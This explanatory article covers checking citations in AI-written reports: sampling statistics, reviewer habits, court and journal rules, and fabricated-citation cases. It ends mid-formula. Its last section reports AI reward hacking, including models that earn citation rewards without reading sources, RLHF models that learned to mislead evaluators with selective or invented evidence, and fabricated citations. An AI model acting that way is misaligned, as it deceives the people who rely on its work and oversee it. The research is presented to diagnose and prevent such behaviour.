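In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, Janse van Rensburg (2025) had an AI agent look up all 916 references in a doctoral thesis. The job took about 90 minutes, or six seconds per reference. Janse van Rensburg contrasts this with months of manual work, but did not time anyone doing it.

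Checking that a source supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists, and the time depends heavily on how precisely the citation points to the evidence. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) timed people checking AI summaries of news stories. They took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole passages, 14 seconds when it cited exact stretches of text, and 9 seconds when those stretches were shorter. News stories are easy to read, so research papers will usually take longer.

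In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators judged each of 1,913 claims from AI answers, using up to ten web pages that software had selected. The work cost about $7.50 per claim.

The hardest claims can take hours to check, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which PhD students verified AI research reports in their own specialties. The students spent more than 400 hours on 621 claims, or roughly 40 minutes per claim, but they went over the claims several times and had to search the wider literature as well as the cited source.

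Checking a citation against a research paper that is already open should take longer than the seconds needed for news summaries but less than these 40 minutes, so three to ten minutes seems a reasonable assumption. Checking all the citations in an article with 50 would then take about two and a half to eight hours. Ansorge (2026) writes from experience as a reviewer in *From existence checking to semantic auditing* that checking every citation is practically infeasible.

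An automated support check is far cheaper. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about 1.2 cents per citation for its method, most of it for processing the full text of the source. Because AI judges make mistakes, their verdicts are more useful for choosing which citations a person should check than for replacing that person.

These times also show that existence checks are worth running. At Jeong's rates, checking whether 1,000 references exist would take about 1.6 hours and catch 7 defects, or about four per hour. Checking whether the other 993 support their claims, at three minutes each, would take about 50 hours and catch at most 158 defects, or about three per hour.

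### How many random checks it takes to find an error

Suppose a share *p* of citations is bad and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a good citation, so the chance of finding at least one bad one is:

chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 8% of citations contain a major error, which is the average rate in medical articles, checking ten citations will find at least one major error 57% of the time, and checking 36 will find at least one 95% of the time.

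| Share of bad citations | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 8% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 36 |
| 16% | 58% | 83% | 97% | 18 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99% | 9 |

A few checks are therefore enough to expose a very bad text, but they reveal little about a fairly good one.

The formula slightly overstates the work for a single text, because a reviewer never checks the same citation twice. Suppose a report has exactly 100 citations, 8 of them bad. The first check finds a good one with a chance of 92/100, the next with a chance of 91/99, and so on. After 31 checks, the chance of having missed all 8 is:

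92/100 × 91/99 × 90/98 × … × 62/70 = 4.5%

So 31 checks, instead of 36, are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad citation. A report with 1,000 citations, 80 of them bad, again requires 36. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the error rate and hardly at all on the length of the text.

### What a clean sample shows

If *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). If the error rate were 3/*n*, only about 5% of samples this size would have no errors, so 3/*n* is the upper limit with 95% confidence. The limit is about 10% after 30 checks with no errors and about 5% after 60.

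Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples, it sets the limit slightly too high. After ten clean checks, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

A sample with no bad citations is stronger evidence when it includes a large share of the report's citations. *Missing data as data* explains this effect for surveys that reach almost a whole population. If you check 30 of a report's 100 citations and find no bad ones, you can rule out nine or more bad ones in the whole report with 95% confidence. The rule of three, which ignores the report's size, would allow up to ten.

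Showing that a text has no errors at all is much harder. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a text that is equally likely to contain no bad claims or exactly two. To be 80% sure that it has none, a reviewer must check 5 claims if the text has 10, or 40 if it has 80, and find nothing wrong. To be 90% sure, the reviewer must check 7 or 53.

A 50% chance that a text has no major citation errors is also too optimistic. If a text has 40 citations and each independently has an 8% chance of a major error, the chance of at least one major error is 1 − 0.92^40, or 96%. If a reviewer checks ten and finds no major errors, the chance that the other 30 have none is only 8%.

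The 96% was calculated rather than observed. Baethge and Jergas had planned to report how many articles contain at least one error, but dropped this because many studies didn't give the figure. The result also depends on the error rate. At 2%, the bottom of the range they would expect for a new study, the chance of at least one error in 40 citations is 55%.

### When the formulas fail

Errors often cluster, because some writers are careless throughout and one misread source can cause an error in every sentence that cites it. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each report, not each claim, as an independent unit in their statistics.

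The 96% figure is lower if errors cluster in some articles. Suppose half of all articles have an error rate of 2% and the other half 14%. The average is still 8%, but the chance that an article with 40 citations has at least one major error falls to about 78%, because most of the errors are in the half with the higher rate.

Clustering of bad citations does not affect the chance that a random sample from a single text will include one, as long as citations are picked individually and each is equally likely to be chosen. But many reviewers save time by checking a few whole sections. Suppose a report has ten sections with ten citations each, and all 8 bad citations are in one section. A reviewer who checks 30 citations at random will find at least one bad one about 95% of the time. A reviewer who checks three whole sections chosen at random, also 30 citations, will find them only 30% of the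 time. Once a reviewer has found an error, though, clustering is useful, because other citations of the same source are the natural place to look next.

An author who can predict which references a reviewer will check, such as the first five, can take special care with only those. The reviewer should therefore draw the sample with a random number generator after the author has submitted the final text.

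Padding is harder to prevent. Bańka and Chudziak simulated texts with two bad claims and a reviewer who checks a sample of five. As they added good claims, the text's chance of passing rose from 22% with 10 total claims to 88% with 80. An author could raise the chance in the same way by citing sources for things nobody doubts. The reviewer can respond by removing trivial claims from the list before drawing the sample.

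The formulas also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad citation. In Huang and colleagues' study, PhD students working without help judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly. Their task was harder than reading one source, but reviewers will still miss some bad citations. If 8% of citations are bad, a reviewer who recognises 80% of the bad ones needs 46 checks instead of 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

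### Checking the claims that matter most

A random sample gives every citation the same chance of being checked, although a wrong date in the background section matters less than a wrong number behind the main recommendation. Suppose a report has 60 citations and its conclusion depends on ten of them. A random sample of 20 will include about three of those ten on average, and has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including all ten.

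To find the important claims, it helps to start from the conclusion and ask what would happen without each claim. Huang and colleagues use a five-point scale based on this question:

| Score | Effect of removing the claim | Share of their sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The main argument collapses | 40% |
| 4 | The argument is much weaker, but the conclusion survives | 35% |
| 3 | The report is moderately weaker | 20% |
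| 2 | Little or no effect | 5% |
| 1 | The report improves, because the claim is irrelevant | 0% |

The shares are one way to divide the checks. Within each level, they were also more likely to sample claims that an AI checker had doubted. He and colleagues suggest prioritizing citations that support central conclusions, numbers or choices of method, and claims with serious practical consequences.

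Important claims can be false as often as the rest. In the answers that Niwa and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the claims directly answered the user's question. Of those that the annotators could confirm or refute, 22% were false, the same share as for supplementary claims. All six AI models tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on the direct answers. A reviewer who has to divide the work with an AI judge should therefore check the central claims personally.

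Checking only the citations for important claims doesn't show how reliable the others are, because an author may have taken more or less care over the central claims. It is usually best to check every citation that the conclusion depends on, then a random sample of the rest, and to keep the two results separate. To estimate the total number of bad citations, the reviewer multiplies the sample's error rate by the number of non-central citations, then adds the number of bad citations found among the central claims.

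### A plan for 60 citations and two hours

Suppose a reviewer has two hours to check an AI-written report with 60 citations, counting a source cited three times as three citations. Suppose also that the report's conclusion depends on ten of the 60 and that most of the sources are easy to open.

| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 10 | Run an automated existence and identity check on all 60, and look up any failures by hand |
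| 10 | Read the report and mark the ten citations that the conclusion depends on |
| 50 | Check support for those ten, at five minutes each |
| 36 | Check support for 12 drawn at random from the other 50, at three minutes each |
| 14 | Correct the errors and write down what was checked |

The reviewer checks the central claims first because concentration fades. Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators were highly focused on the first several claims but did worse as a long session went on. If the conclusion depends on 20 citations instead of ten, checking them would take the whole two hours, so the reviewer should ask for more time.

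It is best to decide in advance what result would send the report back to its author. One possible rule is to return it if at least two of the 12 random checks fail. The table shows how this rule would work, assuming the reviewer recognises every bad citation.

| Bad citations among the other 50 | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of returning the report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (8%) | 68% | 24% |
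| 8 (16%) | 91% | 63% |
| 15 (30%) | 99% | 94% |

The rule catches most very poor reports, but it lets through more than a third of those with a 16% error rate. Even if all 12 checks are clean, up to nine of the 50 citations could be bad.

Now suppose that all 60 documents exist and match their references, but one of the ten central citations and one of the 12 random ones fail the support check. Reporting "2 errors in 22 citations, or 9%" would be misleading, because the reviewer did not choose the ten at random. The random sample suggests that about 4 of the other 50 citations (1/12) would fail, including the one already found. With 95% confidence, the number is no higher than 15.

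An AI judge could screen the 38 unread citations for about 50 cents, and the reviewer could spend any spare minutes on the ones it flags. Those checks should not count towards the random sample, because the judge selected those citations for looking suspicious.

"All citations verified" would be true of the links but would give readers the wrong idea. An honest statement gives the number of citations, what the reviewer checked and how they chose it, the errors they found before making corrections, and what remains unchecked:

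This report has 60 citations, and on 4 December 2026 we confirmed that each one leads to the document it names. We then compared 22 of the claims with the full text of their sources: the 10 that our main conclusion depends on, and 12 drawn at random from the other 50. In each group, one source did not support its claim. We removed the claim in the first group and replaced the source in the second. We have not compared the remaining 38 claims with their sources. From the random sample, we estimate that about 3 of them are unsupported, but the number could be as high as 14.

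## Why reviewers stop at the link, and what courts, journals and conferences require

Few people check citations thoroughly enough to confirm that the source supports the claim. Readers tend to trust a text more when it has citations, even if they never look at the sources, and peer reviewers usually have other priorities. Courts, journals and conferences have responded to AI-written text with new rules, but many cover only whether a source exists.

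### How citations affect readers' trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affected trust among 303 people they recruited online in March 2024. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and showed at most three sentences of each answer. About a third saw no citations, a third saw one per answer and a third saw five. For 110 of the people who saw citations, the links came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. The other 87 got links that the software picked at random from those for other participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

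The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The small difference between one and five could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their evidence is weak. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. They did not test that gain across all the answers, and it could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

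A citation counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. This happened for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 42% of the participants who saw citations did it at least once. Seeing the address is less than an existence check, because an address alone doesn't show that the page exists. Participants could only get a source's address this way, so they can't have opened sources for more than 9.8% of these answers.

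Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but checking may not have been the cause. They chose when to check, and someone who doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues expected this, since they treat checking as a sign of distrust. They also found that after a check, participants' ratings did not fall on later questions, even when the link was irrelevant. An experiment that told a random half of the participants to open the sources would test whether checking itself lowers trust.

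### What peer reviewers check

Reviewers give citations less priority than a paper's methods, results and originality. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports interviews with 12 peer reviewers, who generally considered citations less critical than other parts of a paper and checked only some of them. It adds that junior reviewers often have no guidance on how to evaluate citations.

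In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%. The question doesn't distinguish looking up a reference from reading it, so probably fewer than the other seven reviewers compare claims with sources.

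Reviewers stop at the link partly because checking whether each source in an article supports its claim can take hours. Denny and colleagues argue that reviewers should not have to audit every reference, and that authors should verify every work they cite.

This is a fair division of labour, but some authors don't do their part. In the *GhostCite* survey, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Reviewers who assume the author has read the sources will therefore sometimes be wrong. Suspicious references also often go unreported, because 44% of respondents said they would ignore them or look into them privately.

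### What courts require

US federal courts have long required more than an existence check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe their arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Courts can also punish misreporting without a special rule about AI. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge publicly reprimanded a former government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, for a brief that contained invented quotations and misstated what courts had decided. Renfer had drafted it with an AI tool and had not verified the result.

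Many judges have added their own orders about AI, and Yeary (2026) points out that these vary in scope and consequences. One judge in New York requires people to disclose when they have used generative AI to prepare a filing. The court can't tell from disclosure alone whether anyone checked the citations.

Florida's Supreme Court replaced differing local orders with a single rule in May 2026. *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* requires whoever signs a filing to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, an order to pay costs and dismissal of the case.

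The first half of that phrase covers existence, but the second half is ambiguous. "Accurately cited" could mean that the name, volume and page are right, or that the decision supports the point. The broader reading seems more likely, because the court wrote that it wanted to promote accuracy and was worried about plausible but inaccurate content in general. But a hurried lawyer could check only the links, sign, and believe the statement was true.

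Other courts are more explicit. Guidelines from a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Oklahoma require that cited authorities "exist and [be] accurately represented". The Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a judge issued for a single case, warns of sanctions if a cited decision "does not reasonably stand for the cited proposition". It requires anyone who used AI to certify under penalty of perjury that they personally read every case. People who did not use AI only have to acknowledge a duty to read the cases, although they can also misreport a decision.

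The Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) takes a different approach by having filers describe the steps they took to verify their authorities and facts. A filer could answer "I opened each link" or "I compared each quotation with the decision," so the judge can see which check was done if the filer is honest.

An article in the National Law Review dismisses such certificates as paperwork and proposes a "Hyperlink Rule", which would require every citation to link to a reputable legal database or official website. Judges could then check support more quickly because they could open each decision with one click, but the link itself would show only that something exists at that address.

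Legal databases have also mishandled invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case involving AI-invented citations, the judge attached to his opinion a decision that ChatGPT had invented. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the full text of the invented decision to their collections. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation number.

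### What journals and conferences require

Academic rules focus even more on whether a source exists. According to Denny and colleagues, some computing education venues list fabricated references as grounds for desk rejection (rejection without peer review). The chairs of ICLR 2026 rejected 647 papers this way. The preprint server arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references. One journal forbids such authors from resubmitting the paper.

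The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research, has a broader policy. It allows the ACM to retract a paper if the use of AI caused problems with the integrity of its content. A misreported source could count as one, but somebody would have to notice it first.

Editors have also started to screen submissions. Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one January because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to compare each reference with published bibliographies, then looks up the suspicious ones by hand. This method finds references with no match or only a partial match. It could miss a fabricated reference that published papers have already copied, and it doesn't test whether a real source supports the claim.

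| Rule or practice | Covers existence? | Covers support? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts, rule 2.515 | Yes | Probably, but "accurately cited" is ambiguous |
| Middle District of Florida, order in one case | Yes | Yes |
| Eastern District of Oklahoma, one judge's guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Southern District of New York, model certificate | Depends on the steps taken | Depends on the steps taken |
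| Proposed Hyperlink Rule | Yes | No, but makes checking quicker |
| Desk rejection for fabricated references | Yes | No |
| Proposed arXiv bans | Yes | No |
| ACM policy on AI and content integrity | Yes | Possibly |
| Screening at the *Review of International Political Economy* | Yes | No |

Journals could follow the courts and ask authors to sign a statement that they have compared every claim with its source. Signatures alone would not be enough. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn predicts that some lawyers will certify that they know AI tools are unreliable and then file a flawed brief anyway. Spot-checking random citations in each accepted paper would help enforce the statement.

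### Which errors courts find

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists court decisions in which a party relied on false material from AI. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without lawyers account for 885 of the US cases. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

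The database includes warnings and orders to explain an error as well as sanctions. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a problem.

The table covers the newest 50 cases in an early 2026 version of Charlotin's database, all from 9 to 23 January. The database labels errors by type, and a case can have several labels.

| Type of error | Cases with this type | Cases with only this type |
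|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material, usually a case | 47 | 26 |
| Misrepresented source | 17 | 0 |
| False quotation | 10 | 2 |

This is a small sample from two weeks, but Social Science Space (2026) also found that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database up to December 2025. Jeong's audit of biomedical answers found the reverse, with citations to real sources that did not support the claim outnumbering fabricated ones by about 20 to 1. Part of the difference may be real, because Jeong's models searched databases, while many litigants probably used chatbots that answered without searching.

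Invented cases are also easier to detect, which must account for part of it. An opposing lawyer can look up a case in a minute and show the judge that it doesn't exist. To show that a real case doesn't support an argument, the lawyer has to read the decision, and the other side can reply that it interprets the decision differently. Lawyers overstated what precedents supported long before AI, so a judge who finds a misrepresented case has little reason to suspect a chatbot. An invented case is itself evidence of AI use, and the database includes only decisions that deal with AI. Misrepresented sources therefore tend to enter the database when the same filing also contains something invented, which would explain the zero in the table.

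The entry for *Mendez v. City of Topeka* omits most of the errors that an automated reference checker identified in the plaintiff's brief. The court did not establish whether the brief contained AI errors. Charlotin ran it through the checker, which identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations, but the entry's error field lists only one fabricated case.

UNC Law Library's article makes the more general point that we see only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Lexis plans to label each suspect citation in its decisions as an invented case, an invented name attached to a real citation number, an invented quotation or an invented holding. Those labels would separate errors of existence, identity and support more clearly, but they would depend on the same court decisions.

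### A correction that left errors in place

A lawsuit against Nevada brothels shows how a correction can fail even after the other side has pointed out the errors. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* quotes at length from Judge Andrew Gordon's 2026 order in the case. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) and a local lawyer, Guinasso, represented the plaintiff. After losing a ruling, they filed a motion asking the judge to reconsider. Guinasso had used AI on the motion, which contained false citations.

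In its reply, Bistro, one of the defendants, identified three kinds of error: sources that did not exist, quotations that did not appear in the cases, and real cases that did not support the argument. The plaintiff's lawyers called these complaints quibbling, and their next brief also misquoted cases. Bistro pointed that out too. About a month later, the lawyers filed corrections and an amended motion.

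The amended motion still had two serious errors. It cited *Cross*, a case that does not exist, and *Marcum*, a real case that does not address the point it was cited for. A database search would have shown that *Cross* does not exist, but finding the error with *Marcum* would have required reading the decision.

The lawyers cited both cases to support the same claim, which was central to the motion. They argued that under Nevada law a contract signed because of a threat is void, meaning that it never had legal effect, rather than voidable, meaning that it stands until the injured party cancels it. An NCOSE lawyer told the judge that the argument would stand without the two cases, but the plaintiff's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no existing Nevada law to support it. If the lawyers had started from the claim and searched for authority, they would probably have discovered this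 before amending the motion.

Nobody seems to have taken clear responsibility for checking the citations. Guinasso and an NCOSE lawyer both said the NCOSE team was supposed to double-check his citations, and six of its lawyers were working on the case. The lawyers who reviewed the draft reply had not read Bistro's objections. The judge struck the flawed filings and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's reasonable legal fees.

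NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a brief cited six nonexistent cases and the reply admitting "a serious error" cited more. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that a clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them.

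### Corrections that replace a fake source with a weak one

The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 had more than 500 citations. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven sources that seemed not to exist and real studies that the report misrepresented. The White House replaced all seven the same day. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that five of the replacements were completely different references and two were real studies by the researchers named in the fake citations.

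The updated report would have passed an existence check on those seven citations, but NOTUS found that some of the new or corrected citations still did not support the report's claims.

| Claim | Original citation | New citation | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors overprescribe steroids for mild asthma | A study that does not exist | A real study by Harold Farber, one of the supposed authors | It covers one insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015 |
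| Therapy works better than medication for children's mental health | A real review that did not examine therapy | A real overview by Pim Cuijpers | It covers adults |
| School recess and physical education have declined since the 1970s | A reference with the wrong title, journal and year | The correct reference for a 2009 study | The study compares children who have daily recess with those who don't |

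The asthma citation is the clearest example of one kind of error turning into another. Somebody apparently looked for a real paper by the researcher named on the fake one. Farber had already told reporters that applying the Texas study to the whole country would take a "tremendous leap of faith".

Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, was more positive, concluding that the replacements for the fake citations backed the report's findings and that the report had changed its wording in places. The asthma claim illustrates why the two accounts differ. The original gave a national figure of 25–40% of mild cases, while the update mentions only "evidence of overprescription". Farber's study contains such evidence, so a lenient checker could accept the new sentence, though a stricter one would object that it still seems to describe the whole country. The other two problems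 in the table are harder to defend.

A report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government went through a similar correction. The revised version removed more than a dozen fictitious references and footnotes. Christopher Rudge, the academic who first noticed the errors, told NDTV that the revision often replaced a single fake reference with five or more real ones. Rudge took this as a sign that the original claims had not come from any particular source. His suspicion is reasonable, though the real sources could still support claims that were originally written without any.

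After removing a fabricated reference, a writer should treat the claim as unsourced and be prepared to delete it. According to Vaquill, lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that had relied on them, and a federal court in Oregon called this a cover-up.

### Whether existence rules lead to more unsupported citations

A rule that punishes only fabricated references could encourage writers to attach a real paper to each claim without reading it. The asthma citation shows that this can happen, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

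The direct effect is limited because each fabricated reference can turn into at most one unsupported citation, unless the writer replaces it with several, as Deloitte apparently did. At the overall rates in Jeong's audit, replacing every fabricated reference with an irrelevant real paper would increase the number of unsupported citations by only about 4%. The increase would be larger for models that fabricate often, such as GLM-5.1, for which it would be about 30%.

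Software that prevents fabrication has a similar limitation. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes systems in which the language model supplies only an identifier, and an ordinary program checks it against a database and fills in the reference. This almost eliminates fabricated references, but the model can still misreport what the papers contain. Once the fabricated references are gone, unsupported citations make up nearly all the remaining errors even if their number hasn't changed, so a rise in their share doesn't show that a rule has made them more common.

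Requiring existence checks could have a larger indirect effect, because a reviewer with only an hour would have less time to read the sources. Readers may also assume that "verified" citations support the text. But someone who has to open every source may notice that a few are on the wrong subject. Whether they notice a problem depends on what they are looking for. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, reviewers opened the right article but overlooked the wrong title in the citation.

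Researchers could use Florida's new rule to study how a requirement changes citations, though its wording covers more than whether a source exists. They could draw random citations from filings before and after 15 June 2026, do the same in a state without such a rule, and check whether each source exists and supports the claim. They would need to sample the filings themselves, because court decisions mostly reveal errors that are easy to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsupported citations from 16% to 20%, they would need about 1,450 citations from each period in Florida alone. At three to ten minutes each, checking these roughly 2,900 citations would take between 145 and 480 hours.

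## Training AI systems on citation checks

A citation check can be a training signal for an AI system as well as a rule for writers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. Reward hacking means getting a high reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. A reward for citing sources that exist is easy to hack because a model can get the full reward without reading any of them.

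### A reward that ignores what the source says

Suppose a model writes answers with five citations each and gets one point for every working link. It would get five points for attaching the top five search results without opening them, even if only two happen to support their claims. It would get the same score if it opened each page and corrected its claims so that all five sources supported them.

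A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, none is better than average, so training does not encourage the model to read the sources it cites.

Reading can even lower the reward, because it makes an attempt longer and training usually limits the length of each attempt. In *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), for example, an attempt that goes over the limit gets a reward of 0. The table assumes that this happens to one in 20 careful attempts.

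| How the model works | Average reward, one point per working link | Average reward, one point per supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches search results unopened | 5 | 2 |
| Opens each page and corrects its claims | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Training slightly favours the careless method under the first reward and strongly favours the careful method under the second. Adding points for a correct answer would not fix the first reward, because a model can answer correctly and still cite a page it has not read.

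### Rewarding what people approve

Human raters have the same weakness if they lack time to read. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is a prediction of people's ratings. A small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At an ordinary reading speed, they could have read about a fifth of it.

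Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, but barely improved the answers. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers, and the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% when the reward was based on ratings of similar answers. The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, among other methods.

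A programming experiment in the same study used a surface check as its reward. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of about 34 on average. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness.

These models are now old and had about seven billion parameters. Evaluators with an hour per answer would also be harder to mislead, but in many real citation checks, the checker spends only about three minutes with a long source.

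### Whether fabricated citations are reward hacking

Zain Naboulsi tested this idea on citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026). Naboulsi pre-registered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third ask for well-known sources, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for sources that don't exist. Twelve checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) answered from memory, without web search. They belong to three open-weight model families with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family has a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

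The citations were checked using databases and a model judge, and an answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. For rarely cited sources, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training.

The base models hardly cited anything, so they were not more careful. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final version.

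Most of the rise had also appeared by the end of the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and there is no reward to hack. This counts against a simple reward-hacking explanation, although whoever wrote or selected the examples may have favoured answers with citations.

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt without changing the model. Naboulsi asked each question on its own and again with a request for at least two academic citations.

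| Models | Fabricated answers, question alone | Fabricated answers, citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.27 |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.52 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers do not explain the rise, because asking for a long answer without mentioning citations produced about 28 points less fabrication in post-trained models. When a fourth prompt told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, only 32% of answers contained any citation, compared with 68% for the plain question.

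The fall in fabrication among base models is less reliable than the rise among post-trained ones. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference between the two groups shrank to 41.5 points, because the fabrication rate of the only new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations.

### The failed prediction and a simpler explanation

Post-training increased fabrication about as steeply for rarely cited sources as for well-known ones (odds ratio 1.09 per stage, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi had predicted the steepest increase for rarely cited sources, where a model probably can't remember the real one and benefits most from inventing one.

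With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three checkpoints raised this to 83%, and the estimate was then slightly in the opposite direction (0.93, 0.86 to 1.01). This is reasonable evidence against the specific prediction, but not against every form of reward hacking.

In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless judge would prefer the post-trained answers. He trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number of citations, their format and how plausible the author names looked. The model had no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from a model family it had not seen in training.

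The preference model preferred post-trained answers 86% of the time, almost entirely because of the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 51.6%, and most of those pairs were ties. The model had also trained on a set in which half the answers were post-trained, apparently to recognise them. The result therefore shows that counting citations is enough to pick out post-trained answers, but not that any company's real reward counts citations.

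A simpler explanation for the prompt result is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that is asked for two citations but can't look them up may invent them to comply. Asking for more citations also gives each answer more chances to contain an invented one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the 15-checkpoint data, the odds ratio for the prompt result fell from 6.75 to 2.28.

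Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven", which seems right because the study compares finished checkpoints and never changes a reward. To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, for example one that counts citations and one that checks them.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, about one in five of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts was wrong, and nobody else repeated the labelling. The 47.8-point difference includes a correction for database matches that had wrongly passed as real, and without that correction it is 33.5 points. Both differences are large, but they were measured only in fairly small open-weight models without search.

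The study also provides little evidence about real sources that do not support their claims. Its judge was instructed not to assess support, so a real paper attached to the wrong claim would normally have passed. Evidence on that problem has to come from systems that search.

### Rewarding use of the evidence

Developers often train search agents with a reward that combines correct formatting with a correct final answer:

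reward = λ × format + (1 − λ) × correctness

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The formula contains nothing about the retrieved text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, trained an agent this way and found that 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page. In another test, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content", and an agent with this kind of training often carried on as if it had found what it needed.

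Their alternative, also called Proof-of-Use, has three parts:

1. Every retrieved snippet gets an identifier. After each search, the model has to say whether the results were helpful and, if they were, cite the identifiers of the useful ones. It scores +1 if the format is right, the citations are consistent with its verdict and every identifier is real. Otherwise it scores −1.
2. The training program alters the evidence and measures how far the model's verdict moves. If the model had said "helpful", the program replaces the cited snippets with text on an unrelated topic. If it had said "not helpful", the program inserts a relevant-looking snippet that another model has written.
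3. A model judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports the final answer.

The first part is an existence check, because an irrelevant snippet with a real identifier also earns +1. The second part makes the model's verdict depend on the text. If *q* is the probability of "helpful" with the real evidence and *q′* is the probability after the change, the reward is:

- *q* − *q′* if the model had said "helpful"
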